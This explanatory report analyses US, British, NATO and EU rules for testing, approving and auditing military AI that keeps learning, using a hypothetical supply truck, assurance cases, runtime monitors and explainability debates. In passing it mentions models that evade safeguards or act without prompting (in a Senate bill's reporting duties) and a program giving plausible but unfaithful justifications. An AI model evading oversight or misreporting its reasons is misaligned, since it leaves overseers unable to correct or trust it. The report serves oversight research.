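The armed services must also train operators and commanders to understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do, and must review that training periodically. If the system keeps learning, the training could become wrong between reviews. A course written in March would teach operators that the truck goes around loose cloth, but by mid-April the truck would be driving over it.

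### New tests after a change

Before a weapon enters full service, it goes through operational testing, in which military users try it under realistic conditions. The directive requires system data to be collected after the first round, as the Pentagon's director of operational testing instructs. "Any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate tests to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

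Read literally, "any further changes" includes a learning update. The truck behaved differently on 12 April than on 12 March, and the test on people lying in the road was directly relevant to a safety feature. But other clauses suggest that the drafters were thinking of changes that people make. Testers must confirm that staff can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new input data. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must also verify that such reprogramming would be fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. In both cases, somebody has noticed a problem and decided to change the software.

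If each nightly update counts as a change under the clause, the armed truck needs some form of testing about 30 times a month. If it doesn't, the truck's behaviour could drift far from what testers approved without triggering the clause.

Another clause partly closes this gap by requiring the service that owns the weapon to arrange monitoring that identifies when changes to the weapon's design or surroundings call for more testing. For weapons that need senior approval, the monitoring must also cover changes in data inputs and use. None of these terms clearly includes a change in what the weapon has learned, though a cautious tester could treat new weights as a change in design.

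Testers also need to look for the right kind of change. The directive tells them to identify and test each new "operating state" (a new value of the variables that describe a system's status). A change in how the system can move between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The April update might well have produced no new state, since the truck could already continue, stop or take a detour. The update changed how the truck chose between them. The test for degraded safety features would catch the problem if it included people lying down.

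Decision records could help testers decide when to run that test, though they can't replace it. A sudden fall in the average "person" score for loose cloth would be a good reason to run it. Under the directive, the director of operational testing sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. The director could therefore require programmes to save intermediate decisions without an amendment to the directive, or could require only a count of failures.

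### When a changed weapon needs new approval

Three officials must approve weapons that need senior approval: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and another under secretary, who differs between the two stages. A modified weapon needs approval again if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones and take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. The same applies to substantial changes in its missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy countermeasures it is likely to face.

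The directive gives no threshold for "substantially" and leaves room for argument about what an algorithm is. The April update changed only the weights, not the truck's code. A programme manager could say that the algorithm was the same, while a tester could reply that the weights determine whether the truck detects a person. The tester has the better argument if the aim is to control what the weapon does.

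The wording at least makes clear that each new version should be compared with the one officials approved, not the previous night's version. Suppose engineers test the truck on a fixed set of 1,000 situations, and each nightly update changes its choice in 10 of them. If no two updates affect the same situation, after 30 nights the truck chooses differently from the approved version in 300 situations, or 30 percent. Anyone comparing each version only with the previous one would never see a difference of more than 1 percent. To apply the clause to a learning weapon, the army would have to keep the approved version and its test results.

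The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the rules on testing or explainable technology. Congress requires the Pentagon to give notice within 30 days of issuing a waiver, including its reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration, according to AGORA's summary of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

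Outsiders know little about how the review has worked. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense examined a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. That would mean either that no programme had met the conditions for review or that any that did had received a waiver. Later statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as saying little about how it applies the directive.

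### A directive under revision

The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive in 2012 and the current one on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the new version was due by early September. In August, *DoW Directives*, the official list from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense), still showed the 2023 version unchanged. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a replacement since.

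The testing clauses could be among those that change. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. For weapons that learn, shortening testing after fielding would matter as much as shortening it before.

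### The "traceable" principle

The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "traceable" principle requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how the military operates it. The methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation must also be transparent and open to audit. The principle does not require a system to record how it reached each decision.

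For the truck, this would mean documents showing where the training pictures came from, who labelled them, how well the classifier did in tests, and why engineers set the limit for the person score at 0.05. The decision record for 12 March contains none of this. Even with a complete set of design documents, the army might still be unable to find out why the truck took the farm track that morning.

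| Question | Traceability documents | Decision record |
|---|---|---|
| What pictures trained the classifier? | Yes | No |
| Why is the limit 0.05? | Yes, if engineers wrote down their reasons | No |
| What did the truck detect on 12 March? | No | Yes |
| Which options did it reject? | No | Yes |

Learning in the field makes this distinction less clear. The truck's forty runs before the April update were both deliveries and training data, so the record of them is part of the classifier's development history. An army that took the principle seriously would have to keep those training records and the old weights, because its original documents describe a classifier that no longer exists. This requirement isn't explicit in the principle, so a programme could claim compliance using only documents written before the truck's first run.

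### What binds and what only advises

A Pentagon directive is an internal order that the armed services must follow, but the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A supplier has to meet its terms only if a contract or another law requires it to. The duty to give notice of waivers is firmer because it is in a statute.

The 2020 principles apply to all the Pentagon's AI, including the unarmed truck's. The directive makes them a requirement for weapons, while for other systems their authority comes from the defence secretary's memorandum. A later memorandum, from May 2021, set six "tenets" for what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of these efforts for Congress's auditors, told NPR that the 2021 memorandum was "not a department instruction" but something the department had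 signalled that people should implement (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

The Pentagon's 2025 guidebooks on testing autonomous and AI-enabled systems have even less force. They offer advice, which a programme can ignore without breaking any rule. Cognitive instrumentation, a method in the guidebooks for capturing perception, reasoning and planning, is therefore optional unless someone requires it. The army could write it into the truck's requirements and the supplier's contract, much as Porter and colleagues recommend for recording in general.

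### How practice compares

The best recent evidence on whether programmes follow the softer rules comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the Pentagon's work on Responsible AI. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI project each. The projects included AI agents and software for recognising targets.

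All ten had taken at least one step towards proper governance of their project, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Other answers were less reassuring:

| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 of 10 said none did |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
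| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |

The three who didn't know about monitoring are the most worrying for adaptive software, because a service can retest a weapon after its behaviour changes only if somebody notices the change. The count alone doesn't show whether the four offices that had identified no risks had low-risk projects or didn't look hard enough.

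Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, as GAO cautions. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. Even if GAO had drawn its ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Some projects were at an early stage when GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025, so a few offices may have settled their monitoring plans since. The survey asked about the tenets, so it does not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09.

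GAO also found weaknesses in the bodies meant to help. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties and how often it should meet. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 implementation plan, 29 were unfinished in April. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but NPR reported that it had done neither by 22 October.

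*Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's blog post about the audit, reports that an Air Force respondent to the survey said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Porter and colleagues had complained of the same obstacle in 2020. The requirement for technology that staff can explain is hard to meet if the supplier won't tell them how it works.

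The Pentagon now gives speed a higher priority. Its January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI first" force and sets new timelines for development. The strategy also redefines Responsible AI to include using models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. It doesn't repeal the directive's testing rules, but it gives programmes a reason to do only the minimum testing those rules require.

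### A bill on commercial models

Some of the pressure for more openness now comes from Congress. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, proposed by Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand. The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four companies that make leading AI models, so some suppliers could meet this threshold.

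The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. Companies would then have to report, among other things:

- who has access to a model's weights and training
- their security measures, and any theft of or tampering with data or models
- cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting

They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model after finding it material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

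The bill would give the Pentagon a right to general information about a company and its model, which testers have asked for and struggled to get. As Vincent describes it, the bill would not require the company to record why its model recommended a particular route on a particular morning. A model that learned every night could also change about 90 times between certifications, and the company would have to report a change before the next certification only if it noticed something serious.

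As of 8 October 2026, the senators had only proposed the bill, and there seem to have been no reports of progress since. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it. A separate provision already in the 2026 defence authorisation act deals with a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to LawAI, a research institute on AI law.

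### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). The first part is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow. It covers AI throughout British defence, so it would apply to AI in an unarmed supply truck. The directive puts into practice ethical principles from 2022. One of these, "understanding", requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so.

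Because it mentions outputs, this principle comes closer to requiring a decision record than the American "traceable" principle does. A commander can hardly understand the output "detour" without knowing that the truck gave a person a score of 0.31. But "appropriately" leaves a lot to judgement, so a team might meet the principle with a good display and thorough training instead of a saved record.

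One of the six Principles of Responsible Use that NATO allies adopted in 2021 is "explainability and traceability". It commits them to AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent, with help from review methods, sources and procedures. The wording resembles the Pentagon's and has the same gap, because an ally could comply by documenting a system without logging its decisions. The principles are a political commitment, and each country decides how to carry them out.

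The EU AI Act of 2024 is the only one of these texts that explicitly requires automatic logging. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants, must be able to record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in operation. Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

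An event log may contain much less than a decision record. The *Brain API* tests found that an auditor often needs to see the options a system rejected, but the Act doesn't generally require the system to save them. It requires more of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

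The Act also covers learning, which the American directive's testing section does not. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but if the system keeps learning, changes that the supplier specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Under a rule like this, the truck's supplier might have declared that updates could reduce needless detours but would never let the truck miss more than 1 person in 100. The April update, after which the truck missed 7 in 100, would then have needed a new assessment.

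None of this applies to the army's truck, because the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even a civilian version would mostly come under separate EU rules for approving vehicles. The exemption depends on use, so a supplier that sold the same recruitment software to an army and a supermarket would still have to meet the logging rule for the supermarket.

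### Would a decision record satisfy the rules?

The table assumes a record like the truck's, with inputs, intermediate decisions, rejected options, the final choice and the software version.

| Requirement | Source | Binding or advisory | Would a decision record satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology that staff can audit and explain | Directive 3000.09 | Binding for weapons | Partly; it helps an audit but doesn't explain the classifier |
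| Interface that trained operators understand | Directive 3000.09 | Binding for weapons | No; operators need a clear display |
| Data collection after fielding | Directive 3000.09 | Binding for weapons, as the director of operational testing directs | Yes, if it holds the data the director asks for |
| New tests after changes | Directive 3000.09 | Binding for weapons; unclear for learning | No, but it can show when to test |
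| New senior approval after substantial changes | Directive 3000.09 | Binding for some weapons; waivers possible | No, but it can help show how much has changed |
| "Traceable" AI | 2020 principles | Binding for weapons through the directive; department policy for other AI | No; it also takes design and training documents |
| Real-time monitoring | 2021 tenets | Expected, but not a department instruction | Partly; someone has to read it |
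| Cognitive instrumentation | 2025 guidebook | Advisory | Largely, if it captures perception, reasoning and planning |
| Reports of worrying model behaviour | Senate bill | Proposed only | No, but it could provide the evidence |
| Understanding of systems and their outputs | JSP 936 | Binding within British defence | Partly; people must also understand the record |
| Explainability and traceability | NATO principles | Political commitment | Partly; it also takes documents and review |
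| Automatic event logs | EU AI Act | Law for high-risk civilian systems; military uses exempt | Largely, if it covers the required events |

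## How can decision records support approval of a system that keeps learning?

Defence rules call for new tests after some changes, but they leave officials to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose the supply truck's engineers want permission for it to drive without an escort. A month on the road in which it endangered nobody would prove little, and the truck's decision records can supply only part of the missing evidence.

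### What a clean month proves

Suppose the truck made 100 decisions a day about objects in its path, and none of the month's 3,000 was a dangerous mistake. If its true failure rate is *p* and the decisions are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 percent:

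(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 decisions, the limit is 3/3,000, so the clean month shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the truck fails less than about once in 1,000 decisions. At that rate, it could still make a dangerous mistake every ten days. A single failure during the month would have raised the limit to about 1 in 630.

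Showing a failure rate below 1 in a million would take 3 million decisions without a failure, or 82 years of driving. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the armed forces already face this problem with explosives, whose chance of catastrophic failure typically has to be below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Nobody can show that with trials, so the armed forces rely on analysis.

The most serious mistakes are also the rarest in the data. If only 3 of the month's 3,000 objects were people, the truck has had three chances to miss one. Solving (1 − *p*)^3 = 0.05 gives 0.63, so even after a month without a miss, we can't rule out that the truck misses more than half of the people it meets.

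The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. If the truck passed the same 30 objects 100 times each, the number of independent trials is closer to 30, and the limit is about 10 percent. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that sampling can settle the matter at all, because nobody knows how often each situation will occur in the field, even when no enemy is trying to create difficult ones.

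Testers can't try every condition a system might face. The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action could easily combine into billions or trillions of different conditions. A simulator that tested one per second would need about 32 years for a billion and 32,000 years for a trillion.

These results apply only to the version that engineers tested. If the truck updated its weights every night, each version would make just 100 decisions, enough to show a failure rate below about 3 percent. Engineers could combine the thirty days' decisions only if they had good reason to think that the updates hadn't changed the relevant behaviour. The April update did change it, making the truck worse at recognising people lying down. The guidebook warns that a system can "forget" its training for rare but important situations if its everyday work doesn't include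 them. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, learning in the field eventually replaces nearly all of the original training.

### An assurance case for the truck

No single kind of evidence is enough, so engineers can combine several in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In the guidebook's version, they break a broad claim into narrower ones, explain how the evidence supports each, and list "defeaters", facts that would undermine a claim. *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems*, from the systems engineering research centre SERC, proposes a similar approach for software that keeps changing. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's method, in which a "warrant" links the evidence to the claim.

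The truck's main claim might be that, with the weights of 11 March, it can safely carry supplies between the two depots in daylight without an escort. A small case for it could look like this:

| Narrower claim | Main evidence | Possible defeater | Do decision records help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner never continues when the person score is above 0.05 | Code inspection; 3,000 decisions without a violation | A part of the code that the truck has not yet used | Yes |
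| People on this road get a score above 0.05 | Test images; patrols' checks of what was really there | Test images that don't resemble the road | Partly |
| They get that score because the classifier detects them | Replays with parts of the image removed | A misleading cue that nobody thought to remove | Yes, with saved images and weights |
| The same will happen at night, in snow and on other roads | Tests in those conditions | Conditions that nobody tested | Very little |
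| The truck is running the version that engineers tested | Software version in every record | A learning update | Yes |

Records help only partly with the second claim, because someone still has to check whether an object with a person score of 0.03 was in fact a person. Records can't establish the fourth claim, because they come only from conditions the truck has already encountered. But if the saved weather data begin to include snow, engineers at least know that the truck has left the conditions covered by the case.

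The guidebook acknowledges that assurance cases take a lot of work, can become intricate, and don't easily yield an overall level of confidence. Learning makes them harder to maintain. The April update undermined every claim about the classifier at once, but not the claim about the planner, which doesn't learn. Engineers therefore have to redo less of the case if they keep critical code separate from code that changes often.

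### Right choices that depend on the wrong cue

To check the third claim, engineers might draw 200 records from the whole fleet in which a truck correctly stopped or turned off for a person. Many of these people would be road workers, who usually put out traffic cones. The engineers would blank out the cones, leave the people in the pictures, and replay the decisions.

The person score stays above 0.05 in 190 cases and falls below it in the other 10, where the truck would have driven on. All 200 choices were right, but 10 of them, or 5 percent, depended on a cone.

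Someone who looked only at the outcomes would count 200 trials without a failure and use the 3/*n* rule to put the failure rate below 1.5 percent. But on a road without cones, the trucks would miss about 5 percent of the people, more than three times that limit. (With a sample of this size, the true figure could be from about 2 to 9 percent.) The rule is correct for roads like those in the sample, but no one could tell from the outcomes alone that cones are part of what makes those roads alike.

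The trucks might not unlearn this habit with experience. Their reward depends on delays and on whether they endanger people, and none of the ten choices endangered anyone, so nothing would penalise the reliance on cones. Engineers could correct it by adding pictures to the training data that show people or cones but not both.

A blanked-out patch can confuse a classifier by itself, so engineers should also try replacing the cones with ordinary road surface before drawing conclusions.

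### Testing a model of how the truck decides

Porter and colleagues want testers to obtain a model of how a system decides, then verify and validate that model before anyone uses it to predict the system's behaviour in new situations. Testers can read the planner's model from its code, but they have to infer the classifier's model from experiments like the audit.

Experiments can reveal some models' flaws before expensive testing begins. If they show that a car finds the edge of the road by the painted lines, engineers can predict trouble on gravel roads without a field trial.

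If the model seems reasonable, testers use it to predict what the system will do, and look for cases that prove it wrong. Suppose that under one model the classifier responds to human shapes, and under another it sometimes needs a cone too. Detecting another 500 workers beside cones would fit both models. Trials with people and no cones would be far more useful because they would distinguish the two.

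A surprisingly good result also counts against a model. If testers expect the truck to miss people in fog and it detects every one, they understand the classifier less well than they thought, and their predictions for other conditions deserve less trust. Porter and colleagues suggest that bad but predictable behaviour may be easier to tolerate than good behaviour nobody can explain, because commanders can plan around behaviour they can predict.

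Building a model of a neural network takes a lot of realistic data. For a vehicle that moves in response to what it senses, that data has to come from a simulator or live trials. Testers cannot judge whether a simulator is realistic enough without knowing which features matter to the network, which is what they hoped to learn from the simulator. The usual compromise is to use simulation to justify limited live tests, then use the test results to correct both the simulator and the model.

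After a learning update, testers can rerun the earlier experiments with the new weights to see which predictions now fail, instead of starting again.

### Licences that widen with the evidence

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes approving such systems the way governments license drivers. Authorities license a person to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes when they consider the evidence sufficient, without requiring proof that the person will never crash.

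Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that has trouble with wind. It might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground, then for either stronger winds or ground with obstacles, but not both, and finally for general use. The truck could start on the depot road in dry daylight. Its decision records from those runs would then count as evidence for a licence to drive at night or on other roads.

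A person or program must judge whether the recorded behaviour was good. Tate and colleagues call an independent standard for this judgement a "normative oracle". It doesn't have to specify the best choice in advance. For example, recognising that a vehicle has got stuck is much easier than picking a route across rough ground.

After a system has learned, testers would retest it and might widen or narrow its licence. If they narrowed it, the army might be able to restore the original version. A growing mismatch between the system's decisions and the standard could also trigger a recall.

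The comparison with drivers is limited because examiners rely partly on knowing how other people see the road when they pass someone after a short road test. They don't check, for example, whether a candidate can recognise a pedestrian who isn't standing next to a traffic cone. Porter and colleagues warn against assuming that machines share this common sense, so licensing a machine requires much more evidence about how it makes decisions. In 2016, Tate and colleagues judged existing test methods insufficient to support fielding autonomous systems that learn, and found few practical ways to combine approvals of separate parts into approval of the whole system.

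Porter and colleagues suggest a way to collect evidence about functions that are too dangerous to try. Hospitals let new doctors do simpler work under supervision, and senior doctors ask them what they would do in harder cases. Similarly, an autonomous fighter aircraft might at first fly only reconnaissance missions while recording what it would have done with its riskier capabilities. Porter and colleagues call this graded autonomy. For the truck, it might have three stages:

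| The truck may | It only records |
|---|---|
| Stop for every object and wait for the operator | Whether it would have taken a detour or driven on |
| Take detours by itself | Which objects it would have driven over |
| Drive over debris by itself | Nothing further |

These "shadow" decisions come from real roads, and a wrong one harms nobody. If the truck would have driven over something that the operator then identified as a person, engineers learn about the fault without an accident. But it still takes 3,000 shadow decisions without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and the engineers have to freeze the software while they collect them. A shadow decision also can't show what would have happened next, such as whether the farm track would have been muddy.

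### Reviewing what the truck has learned

Sparrow and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a system could keep learning in the field but act on its new beliefs only after people had examined them. Porter and colleagues went further and advised the Pentagon not to pursue systems whose decision-making changes during operations. Instead, they proposed that vehicles save data from unfamiliar situations, and that developers check the data, retrain the software periodically and test it before sending it to the whole fleet. In case the Pentagon fielded continuously learning systems anyway, they recommended that the units using them run simple checks often and that experts run more thorough checks less often.

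Agents that write down lessons can now learn something from a single task, which weakens one of their arguments. They doubted that a single vehicle could gather enough experience to learn anything useful, since OpenAI's game-playing program had needed the equivalent of 10,000 years of play. Their other argument, that a system that changes continuously needs continuous testing, still holds because some of the changes will make it worse.

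Under such a policy, the truck would have kept its March weights in April while engineers examined the proposed new ones. The engineers could rerun the month's 3,000 saved decisions with the new weights and look only at the choices that changed. Those might be the nine detours around loose cloth that patrols had found harmless. A reviewer would see nine improvements and no new mistakes, and might well approve the update.

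The month's records included nobody lying in the road, so only the separate test images would reveal the danger. Replaying decision records is a good way to find out what an update changes in familiar situations, but engineers also need a permanent set of tests for rare, serious ones.

Waiting does little harm in the truck's case, since the nine needless detours took 36 minutes in total. It could be harder to justify for software that defends a computer network, where Sparrow and colleagues note that attacks may change faster than people can respond.

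### A monitor that can overrule the truck

Runtime assurance can also limit the risk from a learned mistake. A separate program monitors the system and takes over if the system approaches a limit. The guidebook describes this program as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, meaning that it always responds the same way to the same inputs. It doesn't need information about why the software chose an action.

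In the truck, the monitor might take its data straight from the laser scanner and ignore the classifier. It could brake if anything taller than 15 centimetres is in the lane, unless the operator has cleared it. At 10 metres per second, the truck travels 5 metres during half a second of reaction time. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared takes another 10² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 20 metres, so the monitor has to act at least 25 metres before the object. It would stop the truck for a person under a blanket even if a learning update had reduced the classifier's person score to 0.03.

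It would also stop for most tarpaulins, which would cancel the benefit of the April update. If engineers raised the height limit to 40 centimetres, the truck could drive over tarpaulins again, but it could also drive over people. The truck needed a classifier because no simple measurement separates cloth from a person. According to the guidebook, it is a significant challenge to define the boundary of safe behaviour and check it in real time.

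A monitor has other limits. If it shares a scanner with the driving software, mud can block the view of both. Stopping may also be the wrong response, for example if the truck is under fire.

The monitor can also contain errors, so engineers have to verify it too, which is easier than verifying the classifier. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues discuss formal methods, which use mathematics to check every possible state of a program instead of a sample. These methods are hard to apply to very complex software, but a monitor with a few fixed rules may be simple enough.

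Engineers should also record every time the monitor intervenes. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's system for broadcasting its position. Developers had turned a test for misaligned data into a routine that corrected the problem in flight, but nobody measured how well it worked, so they didn't know how often the data were misaligned or how long each recovery took. If the truck's monitor began braking twice as often after an update, its interventions might prevent accidents while hiding that the driving software had got worse.

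### Stating what the truck must never do

A monitor needs rules to enforce. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that Pentagon programmes concentrate too much on what a system must do. They want programmes to also write down "negative requirements", which are things the system must never do. Their main concern is unmanned submarines, which often can't contact an operator who might intervene.

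One proposal is to derive prohibitions from known hazards and policy, and enforce them in a separate "sidecar" component. The mission software could then change while the prohibitions stayed the same, and testers would check every update against them. This would give officials something stable to approve while the system keeps learning.

How well a prohibition protects people depends on its wording. The truck is already forbidden to continue when the person score is above 0.05. After the April update, it could obey that rule and still drive over a person, because learning had changed the score. "Never drive over a person" is what the army wants, but the software can't tell for certain when it applies. "Never drive over anything taller than 15 centimetres without an operator's permission" is cruder, but the monitor can check it, and learning can't change what it means.

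Fasano and Silva haven't tested their proposal on a working vehicle. Their list of prohibitions may also be incomplete, since engineers can prohibit only the dangers they have thought of. Decision records could help engineers extend the list. For example, if the audit showed that some trucks recognised workers only by their cones, engineers could prohibit unescorted driving on roads without cones until they had retrained the classifier.

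## Should the military use systems that cannot explain their decisions?

Engineers could build an assurance case for the supply truck without knowing why its classifier scores one tarpaulin 0.31 and another 0.03. Such a classifier is opaque, which means people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps in between. Opaque systems are most controversial in weapons, where the decision may be to kill someone.

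### The argument for requiring explanations

The argument has four steps:

1. A commander must judge whether an attack is lawful.
2. To judge that, the commander needs reasons.
3. An opaque system gives no reasons.
4. Armed forces should therefore not attack with opaque systems.

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war, insists in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that people must make these judgements and remain accountable for them. The person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the exact target, time or place, so they have to judge in advance every strike it might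 make.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants users to be able to understand, predict and explain how a weapon functions and what effects it will have, but it doesn't ask for a reason for every choice the weapon makes. For example, a commander needs to know whether GPS or a laser guides a bomb, because the enemy may fake GPS signals or block the laser with smoke, but doesn't need an account of each steering correction. By this standard, the commander of an armed truck would need to know that its classifier sometimes misses people who aren't near a traffic cone, but not what produced each score.

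The ICRC calls firing a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain "tantamount to blind firing". The law already bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, and the ICRC thinks some opaque weapons fall under that ban. It is especially concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after an attack begins. It wants a treaty that explicitly prohibits unpredictable weapons, but on 21 November 2026 states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Experts now have two years to draft a text whose legal force is undecided.

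In *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Salmanowitz (2018) writes that explanations would show testers the limits of a weapon's ability to tell civilians from fighters, though they wouldn't improve that ability. They could also help supervisors notice a mistake early, and make it fairer to hold people responsible for the tasks they delegate to a weapon. She doesn't argue that opaque weapons are unlawful.

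Salmanowitz also suggests that a weapon could be allowed to fire only if its own explanation met certain criteria. This would be safe only if the explanation were faithful. A weapon that generated plausible justifications, as the Frogger program did for its moves, could pass the check every time.

### Wood's objections

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, accepts that explanations help engineers design systems and find faults, but doubts that they are much help to the people who use those systems in battle.

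His first objection is that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Some missiles home in on radar signals, and some ships' guns pick out incoming missiles mainly by speed and heading. A user who can predict when such a weapon will work does not need to explain its choices. This is true, but these weapons are not counterexamples to the ICRC's standard, because anyone can state the rule they follow.

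Wood also argues that opacity may be harmless where mistakes are unlikely. AI pilots, whose decisions are almost certainly opaque, have outperformed human pilots in several respects in a dogfighting competition. He sees little risk of hitting the wrong target in combat between fighter jets. That low risk depends on the setting rather than the software, so it would no longer hold if an airliner crossed the same airspace.

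More generally, Wood thinks predictability matters more than reasons. But to predict how an opaque system will behave in new conditions, testers usually need to know what its choices depend on. The trucks, for example, recognised some workers only by their traffic cones. Testers therefore usually need some explanation of the system's choices, even if only engineers ever read it.

Wood points out that nobody is there to read a weapon's explanations when it operates without supervision, and that nobody could use a list, written beforehand, of how it would respond to everything it might encounter. He is right about the mission. Before the mission, though, a commander can use a short generalisation that covers thousands of situations, such as "it may miss people who aren't near cones".

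When people do supervise a system, its explanations may mislead them. Wood cites an image classifier that produced two nearly identical heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it was a husky and the other the evidence that it was a flute. A fuller explanation might expose the problem, but a soldier may have no time to read it. The experiments on overreliance confirm the danger, but people in the study by Mercado and colleagues rejected more bad plans when the display showed accurate reasons and uncertainties. Armies should therefore test explanations on the people who will use them before deciding whether to include them.

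Wood instead proposes treating an opaque system like a combat dog. A handler can't read the dog's mind but learns when it will and won't obey. Wood can tell apart six ways his own dog sniffs, and he doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. He wants each system, or small group of systems, to have a dedicated handler who trains with it from the start.

Familiarity is valuable, but it comes mostly from common situations. A handler who had watched the truck drive safely over torn tarpaulins for a month would have no warning that it might drive over a person under a blanket. A learning update could also make the handler's experience out of date overnight. Wood explicitly excludes systems that learn in the field, so his argument doesn't cover the truck.

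Finally, Wood worries that officials will treat explainability as a "check box" and approve systems that nobody is competent to handle. He points to the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication, and doubts that explainable software would have prevented the disaster. He may well be right about the cause, but the Navy's investigators could compare the crew's beliefs with the ship's recorded data, which showed that the airliner was climbing when some of the crew thought it was descending.

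### People misreport their reasons too

It may seem unfair to demand explanations from machines when armies already rely on soldiers whose brains nobody can inspect. Soldiers can at least say why they acted, but psychologists have long doubted such accounts. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people were unaware of what had influenced them. It concluded that people often explain their behaviour by naming a plausible cause, without observing the real one. Such explanations are sometimes correct, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

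In one experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely to write them moved towards the view in the essay. When researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and said it hadn't changed. In another experiment, people who were afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to a steady heartbeat they believed was their own. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were fake, but they didn't report being less afraid.

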